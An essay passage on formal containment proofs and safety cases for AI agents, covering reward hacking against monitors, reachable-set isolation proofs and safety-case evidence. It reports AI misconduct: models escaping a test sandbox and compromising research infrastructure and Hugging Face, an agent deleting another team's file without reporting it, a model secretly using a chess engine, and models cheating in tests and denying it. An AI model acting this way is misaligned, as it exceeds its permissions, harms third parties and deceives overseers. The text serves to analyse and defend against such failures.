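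Training can converge in the same way. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as models "converging on unintended solutions that provide a high reward". In a simple model, let p be the share of runs in which a model cheats. Honest work earns a reward of 1 in 80% of runs and nothing otherwise. Cheating earns 1 unless a monitor catches it, which happens with probability d. If training favours whatever earns more,

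p′ = p(1 − p)(0.2 − d).

Every mixture of cheating and honest runs converges to constant cheating when d is below 0.2 and to honest work when d is above 0.2. Stability analysis therefore shows how good the monitor must be. But if training also favours cheats that the monitor misses, d falls, and once it drops below 0.2 the honest equilibrium becomes unstable. The developer's estimate of d does not include the cheats that the monitor misses.

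### Proofs that ignore intentions

The case for formal methods is much stronger when the forbidden states concern what an agent can reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that they got past isolation controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, the AI model host. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated also exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

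Engineers can prove that an agent is isolated without predicting its goals. They list everything the agent can affect directly, then everything those components can affect, and continue until the list stops growing. For example, an agent might exchange files with a shared store that other agents read from and that can fetch data from the internet. The first round adds the store, and the second adds the other agents and the internet. The proof fails, but the list shows which routes the engineers must close.

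If they close them and the list then contains no forbidden component, no sequence of permitted actions reaches one. As with arbitrary switching, the proof covers the worst choice at every step, so it holds whether the agent is confused, dishonest or controlled by an attacker. The calculation doesn't involve the neural network, so it avoids the limits on how large a network can be verified. With n components, it ends after at most n rounds, regardless of the language model's size.

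The weak point is the list of connections. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes a second, smaller incident in September in which an agent in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error. A proof based on the intended configuration would have led engineers to conclude that the agent was isolated. They therefore have to derive the model from the real settings and repeat the proof whenever those settings change.

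The usefulness of a stability proof also depends on which quantities the state includes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent whose steps could each look acceptable although the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. A filter that limits each message to 1 megabyte does not prevent an agent from sending 1,000 of them. If the state includes the total sent so far, a proof can bound that total, but it still does not cover a harmful message that fits within the limit.

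Whether using a legitimate tool causes harm often depends on facts missing from the computer's records. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. The agent had permission to delete files, so a proof about permissions would not have prevented the harm. If the system marked which files were in use, a proof could rule out deleting them. Keeping deleted files for a week would help even when the marks were wrong.

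### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes extending such guarantees from computer permissions to an AI system's effects on the world, which requires a world model and a safety specification. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the approach with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple. Its early grants went to mathematical languages for writing models and specifications, and to narrow trial applications in fields such as energy, but these do not provide a guarantee for a general-purpose agent.

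Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), doubts that such a guarantee is possible for the most serious threats. He argues that a proof concerns symbols, and that much of the physical world is too complex to model in the necessary detail. Even with a good model, he argues, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

Hafez and colleagues' robot shows how the approach can succeed and why Dickson's objection matters. Recorded motion was enough for its world model because the robot moved in a plane among stationary obstacles. An agent that writes persuasive emails affects people, and no comparable recording would give reliable limits on how they respond.

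The specification can fail separately. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test that told OpenAI's Astra model it was being evaluated on its own ability to play chess. The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 runs. After Hoang defined "your own ability" as relying on one's own reasoning, it did so in none of five runs. Five runs are too few to rule out a true rate as high as 45%, but the change suggests that some apparent cheating comes from unclear rules. Even a clear instruction may not be a formal specification. A verifier can check that an agent never starts a chess program, but not whether a judgement came from the agent's "own thinking".

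Supporters argue that a specification need not describe everything good. It can forbid a few outcomes, such as a connection to the internet or a payment above a limit, and leave the rest to other safeguards. This is reasonable for outcomes a computer can recognise, but it does not work for "do not deceive the user", because whether a sentence deceives depends on what the reader believes.

Proofs are becoming easier to find. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Agents that can do this may also find proofs about large control systems. They may help draft world models too, but better mathematical skills won't let them tell from the equations alone whether a network cable is missing from the diagram. Dickson's objections are therefore strongest for claims about people and societies, and much weaker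 for a sandbox whose connections engineers chose and can inspect.

### Where a proof fits in a safety case

OpenAI's recent documents show where a containment proof could be useful. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

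In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out four kinds of safeguard: model alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. The emphasis changes across three stages (research, use by staff, and public release), with a safety review before each move. 日本時事新聞 reports that during research OpenAI depends mainly on isolation and monitoring and does not yet rely on alignment alone.

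A reachable-set proof would support the isolation claim in the research stage. The rest of the argument needs evidence of other kinds:

| Claim in the safety case | Evidence | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No permitted actions lead to the internet | Reachable-set proof | The model omits a connection |
| The real network matches the model | Configuration checks and attempted break-outs | Both miss the same fault |
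| Monitors notice a breach | Tests with deliberate breaches | A real breach looks different |
| Operators can stop the agent quickly | Timed drills | The decision to stop takes too long |
| Little harm happens before the stop | Limits on data, money and connections | A small message contains a valuable secret |

OpenAI collects some of this evidence. It has teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to break out of the research environment. It also says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that figure excludes the time before the order. In the September incident, monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after 2.5 hours. At one outside request per second, an agent could make 35 requests in 35 seconds and 9,000 in 2.5 hours. OpenAI has since made the work stop automatically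 when monitors detect internet access, which removes the human delay but not the detection delay.

The isolation proof also stops applying when the model moves to the next stage. Staff then use the model, which has access to the internet, internal messages and source code, so states that the proof excluded during research become part of normal work. The safety case then needs new forbidden states, such as sending confidential files to an unapproved address, and relies more on evidence about the model's behaviour.

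Aviation already has rules for combining proofs with other evidence. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis. They must justify the assumptions behind each analysis and still test the finished program on the computer that will run it. The same rule could apply to a containment proof, with the break-out attempts run on the real cluster instead of a simplified copy.

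Feakins and colleagues criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rest mainly on failing to find problems shortly before release. They contrast this with aerospace, where an engine is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and a test such as firing birds into it is only one step in the argument. By this standard, the proof should influence the design of the sandbox from the start, and engineers should update the safety case until they retire the system.

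They also expect a safety case to begin by identifying hazards, which no verifier can do. OpenAI's long-running agent failed in ways the company's existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. When it replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. The replay tested known failures, so monitoring has to continue after the agent returns to use.

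The agent's own account is a poor substitute for such monitoring. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated in AISI's cybersecurity tests and called it wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards. Logs have been more dependable. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of overreach and deception by agents, no agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. A safety case that relies on logs should therefore protect them by storing them where the proof shows the agent cannot write.
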